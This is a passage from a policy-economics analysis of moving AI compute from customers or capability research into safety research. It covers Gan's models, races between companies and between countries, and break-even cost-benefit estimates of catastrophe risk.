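Within the main service budget, taking compute from customers allows a constant safety share of 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51% instead, with the same loss of services. If the starting probability is 25%, the constant share lowers it to 16% and the early schedule lowers it to 14%.

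The best schedule that Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research. The share then falls in steps, returning to the usual 5% at the halfway point in capability. A simpler schedule works almost as well. It gives safety 26% of compute for the first 30% of the capability gain and 5% after that, which leaves a 52% probability of catastrophe.

"Early" covers most of the 18 months, because capability rises slowly at first and then very fast. On Gan's path, companies make 30% of the gain by month 12 and half of it by month 15.

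Early safety research is worthwhile for two reasons. What researchers learn early reduces all the danger still to come. Customers also lose less by giving up a share of compute early, when companies have fewer chips and weaker models. Under Gan's assumptions, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall by at least 10% a month whenever the regulator is free to adjust both.

Part of this result comes from Gan's assumption that only safety's share of the chips matters for learning. If a constant share produced more knowledge as the total grew, early spending would have a smaller advantage.

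With the main budget, letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the probability by less than another percentage point. Cutting research helps more when the budget is larger. If customers give up 34.5% of their services over the path, the best schedule that takes compute only from them leaves a 36% risk. Cutting research too lowers the risk to 34% if customers can use all the freed compute afterward, and to 28% if they can't use any.

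All these figures assume that the danger stops at the end of the path. In Gan's harshest test, the final model remains dangerous afterward, and only growing safety knowledge reduces the hazard. The probability of catastrophe is then 99.98% at full speed and 99.25% with a constant safety share of 14.5%. The funding threshold rises only to 65.8%, so this assumption affects the benefit much more than it affects the choice of where to take the compute from.

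### The case for slowing down late

The AI Futures Project argued in August that slowing down matters most late in AI development, when AI is most dangerous and most useful for safety research and governance. It criticized keeping compute shares constant because most of the extra time this adds comes while AI is still relatively weak.

Gan's equations confirm that criticism. In the worked example, 1.1 of the 1.3 months of delay come in the first half of the capability gain. Companies spend only about four extra days on the second half, which carries three quarters of the danger.

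Gan's best schedules move safety compute, while AI Futures Project wants to slow capability research, so the two positions are partly about different things. But when Gan's larger budgets cut research, they also cut it mostly at the start. An early cut delays every later capability, so researchers know more when each one arrives, and the extra months pass while models are still fairly safe.

The companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests the effect of timing with a 12-month pause in capability research, during which safety research gets the freed compute. The company then follows the same path it would have taken without the pause. A pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

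Waiting to pause reduces risk noticeably only if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves and early knowledge also loses value. If productivity triples along the path and half of the early knowledge no longer applies by the end, the best time to pause is month 9, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. If productivity triples but the early knowledge keeps its value, pausing at the start is still best.

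A threefold rise seems low, given that Gan also assumes better models make capability research ten times as fast. If they sped up safety research as much, it could be better to use safety compute late. Gan's condition for this requires productivity to rise at least 3.2-fold over the path, though even a larger rise wouldn't guarantee it.

Time would still matter if AI researchers became more productive. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even if AI does most of the work of making its successors safe, the result depends on how much time it has.

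Gan's case against late pauses also depends on the danger ending at month 18. In the companion paper, a pause adds more danger than it removes if it starts after roughly month 15 to 17, depending on how much compute safety gets. By then the current model is very dangerous and little of the path is left to protect. If the danger continued beyond the path, a late pause would protect more and be worth more.

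AI Futures Project most recently advised starting as early as possible, though for a different reason. Lifland wrote in December that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as it can, to gain time and show China that it is serious about an international agreement. The group had already noted that a government that plans to wait may change its mind or recognize the danger too late.

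### Fixed shares or rules that adapt

A regulator has to set the rules before knowing how productive safety research is. Gan tests 13 versions of how safety research might work, varying its productivity, how long its knowledge lasts, spillover, and whether danger continues after the path ends. The regulator commits to constant shares of compute that limit the largest possible regret across these versions. Regret is the extra risk compared with the best constant shares for the true version.

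In the ten versions without spillover, regret is at most 0.15 percentage points at the main budget. With spillover, it can reach 5.9 points. Spillover brings better models to customers sooner, so the program costs them less than planned, and a regulator who had known this could have required more safety research within the same budget. Finding out beforehand how far safety research advances capability is therefore more useful than finding out how productive it is.

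The risk of catastrophe can still be high when regret is low. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the fixed shares leave a 97% probability of catastrophe, compared with 98% at full speed, and no other affordable constant shares do much better. The test doesn't show whether a regulator could reduce the risk further by changing the shares as evidence came in.

Constant compute shares largely fix when capabilities arrive and leave the risk uncertain. A risk ceiling, which limits the hazard each month, does the opposite. The AI Futures Project's August example was a ceiling of 1% a month for each company, and Gan tests one of about 1.6%.

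A company might be unable to meet both this ceiling and the 12-month limit on delay. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Even with all its compute in safety research, the company would need 17 of its 30 months to reduce the hazard that much. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both limits. At a tenth of the assumed productivity, the safety research alone would take more than 14 years.

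One plan devotes all compute to safety research for a year and then repeats the full-speed path. Because total compute has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and safety research gets the rest. The plan meets both limits if productivity is at least 69% of Gan's value. At that productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, but customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose 13% of their services over five years, compared with 0.37% under the main service budget.

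If Gan's full productivity figure is right, a cheaper version with 7.5 months of learning costs customers 4.1%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore save customers a lot, because the regulator wouldn't have to plan for such a bad case.

A ceiling also requires someone to measure the risk. AI Futures Project expected companies to press the assessors for low estimates, and worried that a government might use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares, by contrast, apply equally to every company. The group's August plan partly combined the two approaches by having the government adjust the shares as it measured AI capabilities. Gan's schedules could work similarly, with shares that change when models reach an agreed milestone.

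By December, the group preferred compute limits for now. Lifland favors capping research compute, while Amodei would block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Dean and Larsen expect the year gained from their proposed cap to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use that year to set up a more durable system.

### Missing prices, revenue and rivals

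Gan measures lost services with an index, but the worked example allows a rough conversion to dollars. Anthropic's accounts give a range of $1.82 to $6.80 of revenue per dollar of customer compute, and the square root implies that customers' benefit is twice what they pay. On these assumptions, moving ten percentage points of compute from customers for 18 months would cost society about $60 billion to $220 billion. The upper figure is probably too high, because it implies more than $600 billion of revenue a year.

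If the compute comes from capability research instead, the delay costs between $33 billion and $330 billion, assuming the delayed capabilities would raise US output by 1% to 10%. In dollars, too, whether it is cheaper to take compute from customers or from capability research depends on how much the delayed capabilities are worth.

The 11.5% service budget is also Gan's choice, and the model doesn't weigh services against lives. At $34 trillion for each percentage point of risk, a regulator who accepted Gan's estimates of the danger would let customers lose much more. With a budget that large, some of the compute should come from research even if customers could use all of it later.

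Gan assumes that total compute keeps growing at the same rate under every rule. But customers' payments help pay for the chips, so a company that serves fewer customers may have less to spend on compute later. Gan defends the assumption by arguing that companies commit to most of their compute years in advance. That is reasonable for a modest cut lasting 18 months, but much less so for a plan that leaves a company without customers for 30 months.

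The model also contains only one frontier company, so customers can't switch to a competitor. The 12-month limit represents a rival, but that rival never reacts to what the company does.

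## How competitors and rival countries change the cost

The cost of moving compute to safety research also depends on who takes part. A company that acts alone can lose its lead to competitors while most of the danger remains. If every company in a country takes part, none falls behind the others, but a rival country may catch up. Rival countries that act together avoid that problem too, if each can check that the other is keeping to the agreement.

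### One company acting alone

The companies' problem, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), is that each can slow itself but not the others. Suppose three equal companies share the compute in the worked example, and each creates a third of the danger. If only one of them moves ten percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety research, it diverts $10 billion over 18 months and reaches new capabilities 1.3 months late. The illustrative probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 69%. It would fall to 53% if all three companies did the same.

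The company bears the full cost of its own delay, but everyone benefits from the lower risk, including competitors that gave up nothing. If it published its safety methods and competitors used them, the risk would fall further, but the company would still be 1.3 months behind.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates when a company would accept such a delay. Three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a competitor by 2.5. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. A company acting alone accepts another month of delay only if the wait lowers the cumulative hazard from its own models by at least

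*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the required reduction is 8.3% a month, meaning a fall of 0.083 in cumulative hazard. If one rule slows all three companies equally, their odds don't change and the required reduction is *r*, or 0.25%.

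Most of the 8.3% comes from the prize. But Gan chose κ so that companies in the model would spend half their compute on capability research, and therefore assumed the strength of the competition instead of measuring it. With a 25% starting probability, the same method gives a requirement of 1.7%.

The table compares these requirements with what the worked example's diversion achieves.

| Starting probability and productivity of safety research (illustrative) | Hazard removed per month of delay | Needed by a company acting alone | Needed under a common rule |
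|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, full productivity | 49% | 8.3% | 0.25% |
| 75%, a tenth of it | 4% | 8.3% | 0.25% |
| 25%, full productivity | 10% | 1.7% | 0.25% |
| 25%, a tenth of it | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.25% |

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a company gains by moving compute to it even when it acts alone. If safety research is a tenth as productive, no company would go first, but all three would accept a common rule. Frontier companies haven't tripled their safety compute, which suggests they expect less from it than Gan does or think the danger is much smaller.

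A minimum for safety research would also reduce risk less if the rule didn't limit capability research. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute leads them to raise capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the compute from customers. The probability of catastrophe still falls, but only to 54%. The worked example prevents this by also fixing the capability share at 40%. The White House accord has no such limit, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

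### What other race models predict

A large safety program could also affect companies through the price of chips. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win the market, and safety. Performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of compute that go to performance and safety, and *A* and *B* are constants. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance, respectively, respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. The chance that a company avoids causing a disaster is *s*/(1 + *s*).

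When companies are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. This is because companies with cheaper compute buy more of it for both purposes, and doubling both amounts multiplies *s* by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling them lowers *s* by 16%, so a higher price helps. If θ is 0.5, doubling them raises *s* by 19%, and a higher price does harm. (One sentence in the paper's introduction gives the condition backwards, but the abstract and the formal result agree on this version.)

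Jensen and colleagues also find that a very large subsidy to one company can make a disaster extremely unlikely, because that company can win easily and still spend heavily on safety. But a small subsidy can backfire. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the work, explains that a company slightly behind may cut safety to catch up, and suggests that discounts for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work better than changing the price for everyone.

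The number of competing firms also affects the cost. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dropping out wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well try to win.

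This could explain why company leaders ask for rules that would slow their own companies. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the same research also found that competitors should slow down when one firm makes a believable commitment to safety. In Gan's less optimistic model, competitors respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is large compared with the rest of a company's value, but speed up if the prize is comparatively small. Even when one company nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction it would get if all three stopped.

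Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* whether companies could restrain themselves without any rule. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance their capabilities while safety advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both race if that risk is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last. Restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because one could build a lead before the other noticed.

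The models differ on how better safety research affects the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favors restraint, because firms can advance in step with it without any risk. In Gan's model, every advance carries some risk, and companies race faster when safety research reduces that risk. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, companies raise the share of compute they spend on capabilities from 50% to 61%. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if they had not sped up.

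### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

A rule for all US companies removes competition between them as a problem, but not competition from China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage is compute. The country has about nine times as much compute as China, and a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart.

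Parrack estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage makes a US company's research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese company's at equal capability. That is close to the square root of 3.5, which matches the compute elasticity of 1/2 in the worked example. A US company that gave up a fifth of its research compute would still be about 1.7 times as fast. Dean and Larsen's 15% cap would make the two companies about equally fast if capability research started at 50% of compute. AI Futures Project's August minimums would leave the US company at about 0.6 times the Chinese company's speed. Parrack's argument therefore supports the worked example much better than it supports the most demanding proposals.

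The United States would also have more compute than China for using AI. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for everything else, including business and the military.

Parrack also argues that a slower pace could recover its cost by preventing setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations about misbehaving agents. If the program in the worked example had a 50% chance of preventing a one-month halt to all capability research, the expected delay would fall from 1.3 months to about 0.8, and its cost from $330 billion to about $200 billion.

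Most setbacks probably delay research less than that, because researchers can keep testing ideas, as they can during Anthropic's pretraining pause. A canceled release hurts customers right away but doesn't stop research. Preventing an accident would save more research time if the accident would have led a government to halt the whole industry.

### Four objections

The strength of the compute advantage depends on whether China can copy US models. It could steal a model's weights or use distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Parrack accepts that theft could erase the lead overnight and that US companies aren't on track to stop a determined government, but argues that slowing down gives the companies time to improve security.

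Copying also makes a lead last longer when the leader stops. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that a follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. The time it needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped is

original lead × (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

Here *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, measured when the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9, a six-month lead lasts 12 months. If the follower copies almost nothing, the lead lasts only six. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, halving the rate of copying extends the 12 months to 14.9.

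Another objection is that US limits on chip exports may not hold. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that smuggling has undermined enforcement. Anthropic describes a 2028 scenario in which the United States leaves loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up. If a Chinese company doubled its compute, the US company's speed advantage would fall from 1.9 to about 1.3, or 1.2 with the diversion to safety research.

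China could also pool its chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China's total compute matters less than whether it can concentrate enough in one company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of compute capacity at 77% and China's at 12%. If that 12% is a share of the world's roughly 16 million H100 equivalents, China has about 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A fully pooled Chinese project could therefore match the largest US developer, but only by taking chips from every other use in China. The gap between individual companies is much wider. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined.

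The US lead in models is much smaller than its lead in compute. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the lead in models at six to nine months. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes the president of the defense company Anduril, who thinks a country that falls behind may never catch up because better AI helps build the next generation of AI. If so, the same effect would also help the United States keep its lead.

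Some writers doubt that China is trying to win such a race. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China isn't obviously acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence before the United States. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It isn't clear, for example, how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

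### When the rival's AI is dangerous too

A safer US industry doesn't protect Americans from a catastrophe that starts in China. Gan adds a second country that starts six months behind, keeps racing and learns about safety half as fast. At full speed, the probability of a catastrophe from either country is 80%.

| Policy in the leading country | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger continues until both finish |
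|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 25% of compute to safety research, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 25% to safety research, 5% to capability research | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly limit on hazard | 97% | 99% |

The limit on hazard lowers the risk from the leader's own models from 75% to 65% but raises the combined risk from 80% to 97%. It slows the leader late in development, which gives the follower time to catch up when models are most dangerous. The shares in the third row match AI Futures Project's August minimums. They work much better than the limit on hazard because they spread the delay over the whole path and the leader still finishes first.

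These benefits depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defense. If it can't, moving a quarter of compute from customers to safety research barely helps. An analyst who ignores foreign AI can therefore overstate a US program's benefit even if the program never causes the country to lose its lead.

A joint pause helps most when it is long. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause lowers the combined risk to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both countries do. The leader can't pause longer on its own without letting the follower overtake it. Together they could pause for 24 months, which would lower the risk to 7% if the first country to finish ends the danger, but only to 79% if it doesn't.

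Cheating gets easier during a long pause because both countries keep adding chips. A follower that secretly resumed research after two years would need only 5.7 months to catch up, down from 12 months at the start of the pause. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so audits would have to be better and would cost more. In Gan's example, audits become too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving their cost extends that to 31.8 months, and requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends it to 25.5 months. The exact timings depend on invented values for what each country gains and loses.

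### Adding a lost lead to the calculation

To include the risk of losing the lead, an analyst subtracts one more term:

net benefit = value of the risk removed − cost of the delay − Δ*p* × *L*

*L* is the harm from losing the lead, and Δ*p* is how much the program raises the probability of losing it. The United States could lose its lead without the program, so using the total probability would count harm that the program didn't cause. Savings from avoided setbacks belong in the cost of the delay.

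The same formula works for a single company, but *L* is very different for the company and for society. A company that loses first place could lose much of its value. Society might lose little if an equally careful US company took the lead, and more if the new leader was reckless.

For the national case, suppose that the United States' lead over China at the finish is normally distributed, with a mean of 7.5 months, the middle of Wang's range, and a standard deviation of six months. The chance that the United States finishes second is then 10.6%. A delay of 1.3 months raises it to 15.0%, so Δ*p* is 4.4 percentage points. This estimate is probably too high, because China would also have less to copy from a slower US industry.

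The harm is harder to estimate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the losing country a separate cost, to distinguish a cooperative race from one that ends in subordination. The table uses three illustrative values of *L* and starts from the case in which the program lowers the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 4.8%. At $34 trillion per percentage point, that reduction is worth $6.8 trillion, or about $6.5 trillion after subtracting the $330 billion cost of delay.

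| What losing the lead would do (illustrative) | Harm (*L*) | Expected cost (Δ*p* × *L*) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower US output by 1% forever | $10 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $6.0 trillion |
| Lower US output by 10% forever | $103 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| Raise the probability of extinction by 10 percentage points | $340 trillion | $15 trillion | −$8.5 trillion |

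The output losses are calculated with a 3% discount rate. In the last row, the program directly removes 0.2 percentage points of risk but adds 0.44 points by making a more dangerous country more likely to lead, so it raises the overall risk of catastrophe. If safety research were as productive as Gan assumes, the program would remove 2.2 points and remain worthwhile in all three cases.

A larger program puts the lead at much greater risk. Under the same assumptions, a year's delay would raise the chance of finishing second from 10.6% to 77%, unless China also slowed down. If both countries accepted the same delay, Δ*p* would be close to zero, and the comparison would again depend mainly on the delay and the risk removed.

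## The smallest benefit that would justify the cost

In the worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, moving compute from capability research to safety research breaks even if it lowers the probability of human extinction by about 1 in 10,000. The lives this saves on average are worth as much as the $330 billion the US economy loses by waiting 1.3 months longer for a 10% gain in output. If companies bought $30 billion of extra chips instead, a reduction of 9 in a million would be enough. If the delayed capabilities would double output rather than raise it by 10%, the reduction would have to be 1 in 1,000.

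### Two ways to state the break-even point

Each of these falls is the program's cost divided by the value at stake, here $3,400 trillion for the lives of 340 million Americans:

smallest fall in risk = cost / value at stake

An analyst who already has an estimate of the fall can instead work out how bad the catastrophe has to be:

smallest harm at stake = cost / fall in risk

In the least favorable case from Gan's model, the program lowers the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 4.8%. Dividing the program's $330 billion cost by 0.2 percentage points gives $165 trillion, the value of 16.5 million lives. The program is worthwhile if the catastrophe would kill at least one American in 20. If the program cost $3.3 trillion, the catastrophe would have to kill nearly half the population.

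If companies buy the chips for $30 billion, the harm has to be at least $15 trillion, or 1.5 million lives, somewhat more than Covid killed in the United States. The risk still falls by 0.2 points, because at such low productivity the slowdown doesn't reduce it. In Gan's most favorable case the slowdown does help, so buying chips lowers the risk by 18 points, compared with 22 for moving existing chips. An analyst therefore has to take the cost and the fall in risk from the same version of the program.

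### Which harms can justify the cost

The table gives the break-even fall for four kinds of harm. The $16 trillion figure for Covid is an estimate cited in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which applies ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The $700 billion figure for the Chernobyl disaster comes from a forum post by ptd (2026), *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*.

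| Harm from one event | Value at stake | Fall needed if the cost is $30 billion (illustrative) | If it is $330 billion | If it is $3.3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans die | $3,400 trillion | 0.0009 points | 0.01 points | 0.1 points |
| One American in ten dies | $340 trillion | 0.009 points | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| A pandemic like Covid | $16 trillion | 0.2 points | 2.1 points | 21 points |
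| An accident like Chernobyl | $0.7 trillion | 4.3 points | 47 points | Impossible |

Preventing industrial accidents would justify a delay that costs $330 billion only if the program prevented about one Chernobyl-scale accident for every two times it was run. The worst AI incident so far was much less costly. ptd suggests it was the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost roughly $3–6 billion. Even the $30 billion program would have to prevent five to ten such thefts to pay for itself.

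A government can justify pandemic prevention using the historical record. Shulman and Thornley point out that a pandemic as bad as Covid happens about once a century, so the yearly risk is around 1%. Cutting that risk by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures they recommend would cost. AI has no comparable record of disasters, so the case for moving a large amount of compute to safety research has to depend on events that have never happened.

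The benefits of reducing different harms add up. Suppose the program lowered the chance of extinction by 2 in a million, the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic like Covid by 0.1 percentage points, and the chance of one Chernobyl-sized accident by one percentage point. These reductions would be worth about $7 billion, $16 billion and $7 billion, enough together to cover the $30 billion cost. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible could accept the $30 billion version of the program for the sake of reducing the smaller risks. If the program cost $330 billion, the same three reductions would fall far short of justifying it.

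A fall of 1 in 10,000 in the probability of extinction is harder to achieve when the starting probability is lower. If extinction has a 5% chance, the program has to remove about a five-hundredth of the risk. If the chance is 0.1%, it has to remove a tenth. Yann LeCun puts the chance below 0.01%, so the program would have to remove essentially the whole risk, and anyone who agrees with him should reject it at that price. Safety research at a tenth of Gan's productivity removes about 4% of the risk, which is enough if the starting probability is above roughly 0.25%.

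### How large the program should be

A program that passes the break-even test is better than no program, but a smaller or larger one might be better still. The right size is the one at which the last unit of compute moved to safety research is worth what it costs. Each unit after that costs more than it is worth, even if the program as a whole still shows a gain.

Suppose that moving the first ten percentage points of compute to safety research lowers the probability of extinction by 0.02 percentage points, a tenth of the fall in the least favorable case above. This reduction is worth $680 billion. Under Gan's learning equation, the next ten points add 69% as much learning as the first ten, and later steps add even less. Taking the first ten points from capability research causes a delay of 1.3 months, and the next three steps of ten add 1.7, 2.5 and 4.6 months. In the table, the fall in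 risk is assumed to be proportional to the extra learning, and any effect of the delay itself on the risk is left out.

| Safety research's share after each step (illustrative) | Benefit of the step | Cost of the step | Net benefit of the whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $680 billion | $330 billion | $350 billion |
| 25% | $470 billion | $440 billion | $380 billion |
| 35% | $380 billion | $660 billion | $100 billion |
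| 45% | $330 billion | $1,200 billion | −$770 billion |

A program that raised the share to 35% would pass the break-even test, with benefits of $1.53 trillion and costs of $1.43 trillion. But stopping at 25% would yield $280 billion more in net benefits. If each step removed more risk than this, the best share would be higher.

Even the first unit can cost more than it is worth. Jones derives a condition for when to spend nothing on safety. With the cost of every year's spending included, the benefit of the first dollar in that model is

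φ × δ₀ × ln(1/(1 − ξ)) × *V*/*Y*

Here δ₀ is the starting risk, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's output would eliminate. *V*/*Y* is the value of a life divided by yearly output per person, about 118. Jones's main values give 0.5 × 1% × 0.69 × 118, or 41 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero.

### Other uses of the same money

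Safety compute also competes for funding with other ways of preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and measures against nuclear war. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average, at a cost of up to $2.2 million each.

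If the program in the worked example lowered the risk by 0.2 percentage points, it would save 680,000 American lives on average. At a cost of $330 billion, that is about $490,000 per life saved, which compares well with the package of vaccines and monitoring. If the risk fell by only 0.02 points, each life saved would cost $4.9 million. The program's benefits would still exceed its cost if a life is valued at $10 million, but a government with a limited budget should fund the vaccines and monitoring first.

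Shulman and Thornley's package also includes up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. The worked example moves three times that amount in 18 months.

Programs that reduce the same danger also make each other less useful. Shulman and Thornley give the example of an engineered disease with a 10% chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying civilization, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would remove half a percentage point of risk, and so would an early-warning system that halves the second. But if both are adopted, the program added later removes only a quarter of a point. Similarly, if countries first agreed on a long pause in AI development, extra safety compute would have less risk left to remove.

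A government could also reach the same safety share more cheaply by helping companies buy chips. In the least favorable case, buying chips removes about as much risk as moving them, so buying is better until the price reaches about 11 times what companies pay now. Getting that many chips in time would be difficult. Waiting a year for new production may cost less than delaying capability research, provided the danger doesn't arrive in the meantime.

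A company's break-even point is much higher than society's, so it matters who pays. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion pays $10 billion toward the program. Counting only the value of its own survival, the company breaks even if its risk of being destroyed by a catastrophe falls by one percentage point, while society needs a fall of only 3 in a million. Companies will therefore turn down many programs that are worthwhile for everyone else. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue to fund safety research. In the worked example, a 10% tax on compute spending would raise the required $20 billion a year.

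### Which inputs change the verdict

The next table starts from a fall of 0.2 points in the probability of extinction and a cost of $330 billion, then changes one input at a time. A result below $1 means the program costs more than it is worth.

| Input changed (illustrative) | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|
| None | $21 |
| A life is worth $14.2 million | $29 |
| A life is worth $5 million | $10 |
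| Companies buy the chips for $30 billion | $230 |
| The delayed capabilities would double output | $2.10 |
| The catastrophe would kill one American in ten | $2.10 |
| The fall in risk is a tenth as large | $2.10 |
| The fall in risk follows Jones's main values (0.0003 points) | $0.03 |
| The harm is an accident like Chernobyl | Less than $0.01 |

The value of a statistical life hardly matters here, because even an unusually low value leaves benefits ten times as large as costs. The effectiveness of safety research and the size of the catastrophe matter much more, because plausible estimates of each span several factors of ten.

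Changing one input at a time makes the result look more robust than it is. Each of three changes in the table reduces the benefit to about $2 per dollar of cost, but any two of them together reduce it to about 20 cents. An analyst who expects AI to double output and thinks safety research is a tenth as effective as in the least favorable case should reject the program.

The starting risk also matters a great deal. When Jones raised the maximum starting risk from 2% to 10%, the share of simulations in which the best amount to spend was zero fell from a third to 13%. Both shares are too low because the model counts only part of the cost, but counting all of it would probably still leave a large difference between them.

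Since effectiveness matters so much, learning more about it could be worth a lot. Suppose the program costs $3.3 trillion and is equally likely to lower the risk by 0.2 points or not at all. Its expected benefit is $3.4 trillion, so a government deciding now would narrowly approve it. If the government could first learn which case was true, it would avoid a 50% chance of wasting $3.3 trillion, so it should be willing to pay up to about $1.65 trillion to find out. A pilot wouldn't settle the question completely, and waiting for the results has its own risks, but it would cost far less than $1.65 trillion.

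### Invented probabilities

The break-even test requires only a judgment about whether a research program lowers the probability of extinction by more than a threshold amount. This partly answers the fair objection that nobody knows whether the reduction is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. Shulman and Thornley make the same point about their estimates of the risk, which often need only exceed some low value.

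To make such a judgment easier, they suggest imagining a huge number of worlds that fit the evidence and asking in how many the program would prevent a catastrophe. They think their package would do so in at least one world in 1,000. For the worked example at $330 billion, the question is whether extra safety compute would prevent a catastrophe in one world in 10,000.

Most people have no intuition for the difference between a 1 in 10,000 chance and a 1 in 100,000 chance, so splitting the question into parts may help. For example, an analyst might think there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe without the program, a 10% chance that the extra research produces an important safety method, and a 50% chance that companies adopt it. If adoption then has a 4% chance of preventing the catastrophe, multiplying the four numbers gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that the program prevents a catastrophe.

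Readers can dispute each of these parts separately, which helps, but errors in the parts multiply. If all four guesses are three times too high, the result is 81 times too high. It is therefore sensible to require a large margin above break-even. With a fall of 0.2 points, the program exceeds break-even by a factor of about 20 if it costs $330 billion, but only by a factor of two if it costs $3.3 trillion. Someone who wanted a tenfold margin would accept the program only at the lower cost.

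### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Another objection is that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can justify almost any expense. If the loss has no limit, even the smallest probability matters, and funding goes to whoever describes the worst disaster.

The loss has a limit here because the $3,400 trillion counts only Americans alive today. A program that costs $30 billion and lowers the risk by less than 9 in a million fails the test, however frightening the scenario. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is also not especially small for one person. Shulman and Thornley cite about 41,000 deaths on American roads each year, which is a yearly risk of about 1 in 8,000 per person, and governments routinely spend money to reduce that risk slightly.

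Unlike AI safety research, a safer road design saves a fairly predictable number of people, and engineers can count the accidents afterward. A safety research program that only just breaks even has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a difference to whether humanity survives, and nobody can tell afterward whether it did. Governments would find it hard to notice that they were wasting money, which is another reason to require a margin above break-even.

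An analyst who counts the program's unlikely benefits also has to count unlikely harms of the same size. The program could backfire, for example, by losing a lead over a more reckless rival or by producing a safety discovery that speeds up dangerous capabilities. If there is a 1% chance that it backfires and raises the probability of extinction by one percentage point, the expected increase is 0.01 percentage points. That would cancel the entire reduction in extinction probability needed to justify a cost of $330 billion.

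### What governments should pay without counting distant generations

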